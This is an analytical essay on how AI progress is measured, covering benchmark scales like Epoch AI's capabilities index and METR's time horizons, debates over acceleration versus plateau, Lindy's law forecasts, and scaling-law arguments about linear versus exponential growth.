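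Elo ratings work well for chess, where being good is nearly the same as winning, but badly for most other skills, because the odds of winning also depend on how precise the contest is. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10 per cent more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 per cent will choose almost at random. Alice's "job Elo" is therefore far above Bob's with the first employer and about equal to it with the second, even though their productivity is the same in both cases.

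The ECI uses nearly the same mathematics, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It assumes a logistic curve, which puts scores of 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent at equal distances, so a model that moves from 50 to 73 gains as much as one that moves from 73 to 88. As Lewis points out, the paper behind the index also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the data about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). On the straight line, the gain from 73 to 88 is about two-thirds of the gain from 50 to 73. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a summary of that paper, presents the method as an early attempt at combining benchmarks.

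Lewis does not think the choice of curve changes the overall picture much. Across models, the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking, so a chart of ranks looks similar. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Selecting benchmarks of equal steepness would instead give an interval scale, but its unit would be the log-odds of answering those particular questions correctly, and we still wouldn't know how that relates to capability.

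Some scales are still better than others. People can often compare large gaps without a unit. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Lewis accepts that capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. A commenter on the post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with its argument.

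Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, and their deviations differ, so thermometers filled with them give different readings between their calibration points. Physicists arrived at a common scale by improving theory and instruments together over a long period. AI researchers may eventually do the same, but they have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, and their measures differ even in the shape of the growth they show.

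### Test scores and time horizons

The time horizon is measured in hours, which form a ratio scale. A four-hour horizon is exactly twice a two-hour one, and "the horizon doubles every four months" is a definite claim that could be false. However, it is unclear whether capability is proportional to hours.

Lewis compared each model's horizon with its raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks that it completes. Both the raw score and the logarithm of the horizon rise in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score. A model that completes 80 per cent of the tasks therefore has a horizon about 32 times as long as one that completes 50 per cent, because the 30-point difference equals five doublings (2^5 = 32).

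The relation is so close because METR gives every model the same tasks, so the number of successes nearly determines a model's fitted ability, which in METR's formula is the logarithm of the horizon. The figure of 6 points reflects how METR spread its tasks over different lengths. The tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, so if they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6 per cent of the suite. If METR had instead spread the tasks evenly over hours, with as many between 20 and 21 hours as in the first hour, the raw score would have risen roughly exponentially until models reached the longest tasks. The straight line in the raw score is therefore no more natural than the exponential in hours.

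Lewis suggests that AI time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and that person's ability. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and AI systems climb three steps a year. Their time horizon then grows eightfold a year, while the difficulty they can handle rises linearly.

Studies of how long people take to answer test questions give this some support. The times usually follow a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor. METR's data look similar. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside professionals on maintenance tasks from METR's software.

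Reading the horizon literally also has an awkward consequence. METR's corrected figures, which Lewis uses, are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update, which came 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, would be a larger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the increase with two earlier steps, starting from the 2-second horizon that Globaia gives for 2019.

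| Step | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to GPT-4 (2 seconds to 3.5 minutes) | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (3.5 to 293 minutes) | 290 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (293 to 719 minutes) | 426 | 1.3 |

Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80 per cent horizon the same step is only 40 per cent as large as everything before it. But any exponential has this property. If a quantity doubles every six months, its growth in the latest seven months always exceeds the total it had reached before them. Changing the unit or moving the zero does not alter this, because neither affects which gaps are larger. Only a nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can avoid the conclusion.

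One could also accept the conclusion. Employers pay for time, and people's impressions of ability may be compressed, much as their hearing compresses differences in loudness. Lewis replies that the same reasoning applies to humans. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would then have improved by many orders of magnitude. A model 100 times better than an average expert could still be far below the best experts. He asks what an average physicist's time horizon for discovering general relativity would have been in 1915.

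This is a good reason not to treat hours as units of capability, but it does not show that doublings are the correct unit. Fithian's analysis somewhat favours the logarithm, because it found that difficulty for AI rises almost evenly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes. But difficulty in that analysis is also based on the odds of success on test tasks.

### Was the acceleration of 2024 real?

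A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot produce a sudden bend. Both the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon seem to bend in 2024. If capability did not speed up then, something about the scales must have changed around that time, and Lewis thinks something may have.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these subjects made up a larger share of the tests, they would also count for more in the index's measure of general capability. The new benchmarks may also have higher discrimination, meaning that a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score. Epoch AI's method is supposed to correct for this, but it assumes that all the curves have the same shape, which is doubtful.

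Lewis found that the benchmarks in the index from 2024 or later had on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ratio was about 2 without the statistical penalty that Epoch AI applies to extreme values. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's study, is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, as one would expect from his explanation. In the mathematics index, the only component from before 2024 has 30 to 40 per cent less discrimination than the others.

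METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions from a collection called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and most of the others are longer projects from a collection called HCAST. Projects should distinguish more sharply between models, because a model must get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on a single step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score rises by 5 points on one-step tasks, but from 35 per cent (0.9^10) to 60 per cent (0.95^10) on ten-step tasks where any mistake means failure. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the raw score does start rising faster at around 25 per cent.

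The same difference could explain why the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine when METR changed its failures on short tasks into successes. A single curve has to compromise between the shallow slope of the short tasks and the steep slope of the long ones. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can follow the steep slope and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length. If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon are not independent evidence of an acceleration, because both switched to more demanding reasoning tests as models moved up the scale.

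Lewis calls his own evidence "far from conclusive". The new benchmarks could have higher discrimination, and Epoch AI's method could be correcting for it properly. Or the older benchmarks could seem to discriminate less because most of the models tested are recent and get close to the maximum score on them. Lewis did not recalculate the index from only the early or only the late benchmarks, because with so little data the bend might vanish whether or not it was real.

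Epoch AI published its case for a real acceleration in April 2026, four months before Lewis's post, so it did not address his explanation directly. Its study rules out some simpler artefacts. In one version of the data, Epoch AI drew straight lines between record-setting models so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. For the mathematics index, it estimated how difficult each question was and how well it distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. The acceleration also has a plausible cause, since in the same few months developers trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, let them write out their reasoning and gave them more computing power while they answered.

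The index also contains evidence against the simplest version of the artefact hypothesis. In the table behind Epoch AI's September update, the reasoning model o1, released on 17 December 2024, scores 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of the older kind released six days earlier, scores 135.2, with an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. Because the two models came out so close together, a change in the tests over time could have exaggerated the gap between them but is unlikely to have created it. A tilt in the index towards reasoning tests could have created it, because reasoning models would do better on those tests. In that case the models did get better at reasoning, and the mistake would be to call this a general improvement. Epoch AI also warned that the speed-up might not extend beyond programming and mathematics, so the two sides disagree less on this point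 than they seem to.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence, partly because little is known about the slower period before it. Epoch AI estimated a 90 per cent speed-up from data in which the interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a range wider than a year's progress at the recent rate. Anthropic's internal scores have grown faster since October 2025, which is too late for the 2024 switch to reasoning tests to explain the change, but those scores depend on the same assumptions about the curves.

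### Hours and money as measures

Another option is to measure something that matters in itself, such as hours of work saved, instead of looking for a scale of capability. Hours form a ratio scale, and a controlled study can measure the hours saved by comparing how long people take to do the same kind of work with and without AI. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists such studies among the few measures with natural units, along with METR's time horizon and the profits that AI agents earn.

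So far, hours saved have followed the time horizon only loosely. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the productivity effect measured in METR's studies of software engineers went from a loss of about 20 per cent to a gain of about 20 per cent, with many caveats, as Lewis notes. The horizon grew fivefold, while output per hour grew about 1.5-fold. A system that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a day's work. Work has also changed drastically without a visible break in the horizon's trend, as when some programmers stopped writing code by hand.

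Revenue is easier to obtain. It has a true zero and an agreed unit, and a customer who pays for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures fit exponential growth, but they are uncertain. Only six weeks before the Axios report, *The Business Times* had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion.

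Revenue is also limited by the size of the economy. If it grew tenfold a year, Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue would reach $65 trillion in three years, more than half of the world's current annual output. A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly calculated that, on its current trend, the company's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Revenue growth must therefore slow soon, whatever happens to the technology.

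Sales depend on much besides capability. Customers may all move to the model that is slightly ahead, so that a small lead brings in most of the money. A price cut can raise total spending if people use AI much more in response, or lower it if they don't. Investors may subsidise prices, and a chip maker may finance the company that buys its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Firms also need time to reorganise their work, so today's revenue may partly reflect what models could do a year ago, and this delay makes revenue a poor early warning. A company might also earn little from its most capable model because it considers the model too dangerous to sell.

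## Is the growth already levelling off?

Exponential growth must eventually slow. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that growth in the time horizon had already started to do so (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted a sigmoid to METR's measurements and placed its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per month, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried sigmoids, but had found inflection points far in the future. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, among its 2026 position papers.

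### A ceiling of a few hours

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 15 models that had each set a record for the time horizon. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the horizons from around June 2025 gives a rough estimate of the fitted curve's ceiling. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum discussion, lists METR's values at the time as 92 minutes for o3, released that April, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. These put the ceiling at roughly three to four and a half hours.

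Some data from late 2025 seemed to show a slowdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5 but had a shorter horizon, at 113 minutes, and one participant in the discussion concluded that the faster exponential some people expected had not held up. Another replied that this compared different companies' models. Among Anthropic's own models, the horizon had risen from 68 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 for Claude Opus 4 to 113 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

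It is very hard to estimate a ceiling from the lower half of a curve. Suppose the record stands at 30 minutes on one date and 60 minutes a few months later. The ceiling then depends on a third measurement, taken after another interval of the same length:

| Third measurement | Ceiling of the logistic curve through all three points |
|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 3 hours |
| 110 minutes | 6 hours |
| 115 minutes | 12 hours |
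| 120 minutes | None, because the curve is an exponential |

A 20 per cent change in one measurement is enough to turn a forecast of an imminent plateau into one of unlimited growth, but METR's 95 per cent interval for GPT-5 is much wider, running from two hours to eight. Data from fifteen models constrain the curve better than data from three, but not well enough to date an inflection point to the day. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* illustrates the noise in METR's data with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. According to the post, the data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods.

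### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The main evidence for the sigmoid is that it fits the data more closely. Its mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 minutes for the exponential.

However, squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. Suppose a curve misses every horizon by 10 per cent. For a model with a two-minute horizon, the error is 0.2 minutes and its square is 0.04. For one with a two-hour horizon, the error is 12 minutes and its square is 144, so it counts 3,600 times as much. A curve that fits the last few records will therefore win the comparison almost regardless of how it fits the earlier years. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 per cent miss counts the same for every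 model, so its method does not minimise the error in minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they and METR fitted their curves to minimise different errors. They also note that they judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and that their own models have more adjustable numbers. Those extra numbers give their models an advantage. When both curves are fitted in the same way, a sigmoid can always fit the data at least as well as an exponential, because raising its ceiling far enough turns it into one.

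Fitting curves by different procedures can even change which one appears to fit better. The forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* claimed the opposite of levelling off, that the horizons follow a hyperbolic curve heading for infinity. A commenter refitted the exponential with the post's own procedure, and it fit better than the hyperbolic curve, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141.

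*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, compared four possible trends in the ability of models: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can curve up or down, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit the data almost equally well, even though they lead to very different forecasts. Epoch AI did test its curves on data it had not used to fit them, but none of its eight candidates was an S-curve.

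Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and these results support that point. The results don't support the paper's title, because if the data cannot distinguish between the shapes, they cannot establish that growth is not exponential.

### Growth in waves

The paper also models overall capability as the product of two components, each following its own sigmoid. The components are base capabilities, which come from training larger models on more data, and reasoning capabilities, which come from further training and from datasets made for reasoning tasks. Because the two are multiplied, a gain in either one multiplies the effect of the other.

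In the fitted model, base capabilities passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The inflection point for reasoning was still in the future, on 6 June 2026. If the model is right, reasoning kept overall progress going as growth in base capabilities began to slow. Epoch AI's best description of the data also treats reasoning models separately, but it uses straight lines, which have no ceiling.

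Ge and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, the product of several sigmoids that flatten one after another looks roughly exponential until the last one flattens. A long exponential trend is therefore compatible with every component eventually levelling off.

In a simplified example, three components each double every year until they reach their ceilings, after one, two and three years. If their product starts at 1, it rises to 8, then 32, then 64, and then stops. The yearly gains of 7, 24 and 32 keep growing until the end, so a plot with an ordinary axis shows no sign of the coming plateau. On a logarithmic axis, the slowdown is visible from the second year, because the product doubles three times in the first year, twice in the second and once in the third.

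Real sigmoids bend more smoothly, but each one that flattens still reduces the percentage growth of their product. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter. A product of sigmoids can speed up like this only if a new component starts to grow partway through, as reasoning did in 2024.

The theorem also assumes that the components should be multiplied together. Ge and colleagues say this assumption is critical and still needs substantial work to validate. They mention *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025), in which a component levels off but task length does not. Suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent it can manage 138 steps, and at 99.75 per cent 277. As accuracy levels off towards 100 per cent, each halving of the error rate still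 roughly doubles the number of steps.

### What the next models showed

New results overtook the single sigmoid soon after the paper appeared. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the same day as the preprint, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That claim was slightly premature, because releasing a model does not measure its performance. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. According to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark*, it was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected the figure to about 12 hours in March.

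Ge and colleagues used horizons from METR's original test suite, but the later results come from Time Horizon 1.1, on which recent models generally have longer horizons. To make the comparison fair, the table gives the implied ceiling on both scales, calculated by doubling the horizons of o3 and GPT-5.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
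| Approximate ceiling of the sigmoid | 3 to 4.5 hours | 4 to 7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20.4) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | At least 16 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models, although METR had published an estimate for it by December 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). Including it would not have settled the question, because the interval around its estimate on the original suite was too wide. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reduced the upper end of that interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, mainly by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

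Claude Opus 4.6 alone does not quite rule out the plateau either, because the bottom of its interval is within the range of possible ceilings. But Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is more than twice the highest possible ceiling, and the two results together make a plateau at that level very hard to defend.

The growth rate did not fall in this period. Dror Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives METR's figure of about 129 days for the doubling time since 2023, almost exactly the same as in January. The method of estimating horizons does not assume exponential growth because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, each model's horizon is calculated without using its release date. They did not challenge the exponential trend in their own analysis.

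The two-component model has to be judged separately because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened only afterwards. At a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's time horizon of 3.6 hours would have reached 10 to 11 hours by that date. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May, so progress was apparently ahead of both forecasts before they were due to diverge.

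METR's original tasks can hardly test the model's predictions for the months since then, because their 16-hour limit makes it hard to distinguish a real plateau at 20 hours from continued growth. Epoch AI's index has no such limit, and its record score rose by more than 11 points between June 2026, the month of the projected inflection, and November. The index's change of method may account for part of that gain, but there is no sign of levelling off.

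The ICML abstract does not address any of this. It repeats the claim that "the inflection point has already passed" and does not mention Claude Opus 4.6 or any later model. It adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Does growth depend on further breakthroughs?

The forecast that growth would level off by a particular date failed, but that does not refute the idea behind the two-component model. Reasoning models brought a new source of growth in 2024, and non-reasoning models have improved much more slowly on Epoch AI's index. Without reasoning or something like it, progress since then would probably have looked far less impressive. Kurzweil's account of successive computing paradigms rests on the same idea.

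The disagreement is about whether breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues state that their model assumes progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, so they use the data only to estimate when the plateau will come. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is likely.

A more detailed model might not predict a plateau. The authors accept that both components could be divided further, into data, training algorithms and network design, but they think too little information about leading models is public to do this. If progress consists of many small waves, the end of any one matters little, but if it consists of a few large ones, the time horizon could stall for years between them. Two components, one of which appeared only in 2024, are too few to tell these cases apart.

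### How long do trends last?

The best-known reply to the paper is Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but he objects to assuming that it will do so at the moment someone analyses it. He writes that United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued. He considers the sigmoid fitted to METR's data the worst of these mistakes.

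These cases show that people can call a plateau too early many times in a row, but not how often this happens, because Alexander chose them for being wrong. His essay also includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for anything better, and the record still stands.

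Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends whose causes we do not understand. It is a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He illustrates it with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

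P = s/(T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is therefore 2/9, or 22 per cent, and the chance that it ends within the next seven is one half. Seven years is the median remaining life, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends would last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own rule is to count "the amount of time since the last change" in the trend, and the most recent clear change in METR's and Epoch AI's measures came with reasoning models in 2024. Counted from then, the trend is about two years old, so the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of a change within the next two years. The formula does not predict whether growth would slow down or speed up, and the last change was an acceleration.

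Trend lifetimes also need not follow the Pareto distribution that the formula corresponds to. In that distribution, a process becomes less likely to end in any given year the longer it has lasted. This may be true of books, since one still read after a century will probably find readers for decades more, but it is false of people, because a 90-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 180. Suppose instead that trends like this one were equally likely to have any lifetime up to ten years. A trend that had lasted seven years would then have a two-in-three chance of ending within the next two. If AI progress uses up something finite, its risk of stopping should also rise with age. Alexander admits that he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

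He offers the 22 per cent only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. He says anyone who knows something about the causes should use that knowledge, as an engineer could have done by calculating the top speed of a ramjet. For AI, he thinks the obvious things to calculate are the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, forecasters who model these in detail expect developers to be able to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

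## Does steady progress depend on exponentially growing inputs?

The strongest argument that AI progress is linear also relies on the growth of data centres and algorithms, which Alexander suggests calculating. Developers have increased the computing power behind their models severalfold each year, while many test scores have risen by a roughly constant amount with each such increase. Vladimir Nesov, who often comments on AI forecasts, argues that progress is logarithmic in resources and resources grow exponentially with time, so progress is linear in time. He accepts that METR's time horizon looks exponential but thinks most other benchmarks fit a straight line better.

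### From computing power to capability

The argument rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training similar models with different amounts of computing power. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants estimated from the data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss.

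To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as much computing power. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put this factor at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. That makes α about 0.15. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, each halving takes 1.8 years:

| Years elapsed | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Halvings so far | Task length at a fixed success rate |
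|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.6 | 8,100 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 5.4 | 729,000 | 0.125 | 3 | 8 |

The number of halvings rises linearly because log(1/reducible loss) equals α log C − log A. The last column assumes that a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to the loss. Halving that error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete, so task length grows exponentially.

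The same scaling law can produce a straight line or an exponential, depending on how progress is measured. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks a model's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes per check, so the benefit runs out as accuracy nears 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting from larger models. Scaling laws therefore can't establish that progress is linear. But on either measure, steady progress requires effective compute to grow exponentially.

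The formula explains the shape of the growth better than its speed. Task length in the table doubles every 1.8 years, whereas METR's long-run doubling time is seven months. Long tasks evidently depend on more than predicting text, and the formula leaves out factors such as reinforcement learning.

Benchmark results also show the logarithmic pattern. In the paper behind its capabilities index, Epoch AI fitted the equation

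capability = k ln(training compute) + b

where k is the value of extra computing power and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The paper used an older scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the central estimate of k, 0.168, ten times the computing power adds 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between those two models. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.30, which leaves 0.25 for growth in computing power, equivalent to about 4.5-fold a year. The split is uncertain, because k comes from just three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with separate estimates from 0.12 to 0.20.

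Game-playing programs' Elo ratings in chess, Go and Hex also rise by about the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a similar finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) as an argument against runaway growth in machine intelligence. However, this pattern depends on the Elo scale. On the Bradley–Terry strength scale, the same programs improve exponentially if computing power grows exponentially.

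### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these returns are far worse than AI companies' charts suggest. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) calls the scaling laws a proof of "poor but predictable scaling". When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily as computing power increased on a logarithmic scale. Each further gain of the same size therefore required multiplying the computing power. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

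Ord calculates that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. He bases this on a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, in which the loss is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.05, so halving it takes 2^20 times as much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had managed one such halving but probably couldn't continue after one or two more.

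Ord's figure of a million is so much larger than 90 mainly because it is for halving the total loss, while 90 is for halving only the reducible part. Ord's figure is based on OpenAI's 2020 formula, which has no irreducible part. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. Halving the reducible part lowers the total only to 1.85, and the total can't be halved because it can't fall below 1.7. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model becomes.

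Ord accepts that scaling may still be worth its cost, because profits could grow much faster than test scores. His main point, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), is that steady gains from exponentially increasing inputs "can't continue forever". Another participant replied with OpenAI's argument that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, so costs and value can grow exponentially together.

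If a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, doubling the time horizon justifies at most a doubling of costs. The participant thought this too simple, and *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives a possible reason. A $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query never could, and then the cost of each extra point on a test would hardly matter. So far, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown somewhat faster than their spending on computing power, so the spending has made economic sense, but that doesn't guarantee that the next hundredfold increase will.

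Better algorithms might also remove the need for exponentially growing inputs. Ord argues that they have reduced the computing power needed for a given result without changing how steeply the requirement rises. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* similarly claims that data must grow exponentially for linear gains. A commenter objected that a scaling law describes only one algorithm, and that much more efficient methods must be possible because humans learn from far less data than language models do. Ord makes the same point about the human mind. However, nobody can tell from existing scaling laws when developers will find such a method.

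### Constant gains in science and the economy

François Chollet argued for linear progress before scaling laws became well known. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote that scientific progress is "measurably linear", even though science already improves its own tools. He expected bottlenecks and diminishing returns to keep the progress of self-improving AI similarly linear.

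The essay builds on a simulation in *The Singularity is not coming*. Chollet imagined a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of work. Researchers entered one at a time, and each chose the most valuable discoveries they could complete in a career of fixed length. On average, the first achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet took this to mean that discovery gets exponentially harder, which cancels out the growth in research effort.

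The simulation doesn't really support this. The second researcher's impact was 61 per cent lower than the first's, but the third's was only 21 per cent lower than the second's. In an exponential decline, each drop would be the same percentage. Progress is linear only if resources grow at exactly the rate at which discoveries get harder, and the model contains no reason for the two rates to match. The pool of discoveries runs out because Chollet made it finite. He allows for new fields that refill it, but assumes that these become harder to find in the same way.

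Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Chollet had claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky replied that world economic output plainly does. He broadly agreed that science had progressed linearly in recent decades but blamed badly run human institutions, a problem he would not expect a single, unified AI to have.

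World output is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it is weaker evidence about research because population and capital have also grown. An economy can grow exponentially while each researcher contributes less and less.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper counts "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, so the figure also covers spending on equipment.

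Moore's law shows that growing research effort can produce exponential progress. Chip density doubled about every two years, more than 20 times in all, which made chips over a million times denser. Research effort grew far less. Bloom and colleagues argue that the doubling time would have lengthened if the number of researchers had stayed constant.

Critics of Bloom and colleagues mostly dispute their choice of measure. Clancy's review of the evidence for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, uses corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from around 100 bushels per acre to 150, that gain fell from 1.5 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity because the percentage gain shrank, while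 others see no decline because each year's research added about as many bushels per acre as the last.

Other critics think the measures miss where progress happens. Kressel points out that engineers have also improved chips in other ways, such as energy efficiency. Guzey and Rischel argue that most progress comes from entirely new technologies, as when cars replaced horses, so returns to improving any one technology matter less. But Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity using broader measures, such as years of life saved by medicine and the growth of firms. Clancy concludes that, with few exceptions, constant percentage growth has required ever more research.

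The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by constant amounts. If he is right, even the economy's exponential growth does not come from exponentially improving technology.

However, total factor productivity is a poor measure of technology. Vollrath attributed part of its slowdown in the United States since 2000 to people spending more on services and workers moving less often, neither of which has much to do with invention. Guzey and Rischel reject it as a measure of innovation. Even if productivity follows a straight line, research effort has risen a great deal, so the line does not show what constant effort would achieve. Constant effort would probably produce diminishing gains, as Chollet's view implies.

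### How fast the inputs are growing

In AI, the inputs are growing much faster than in most of these examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Data-centre spending has risen more slowly. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

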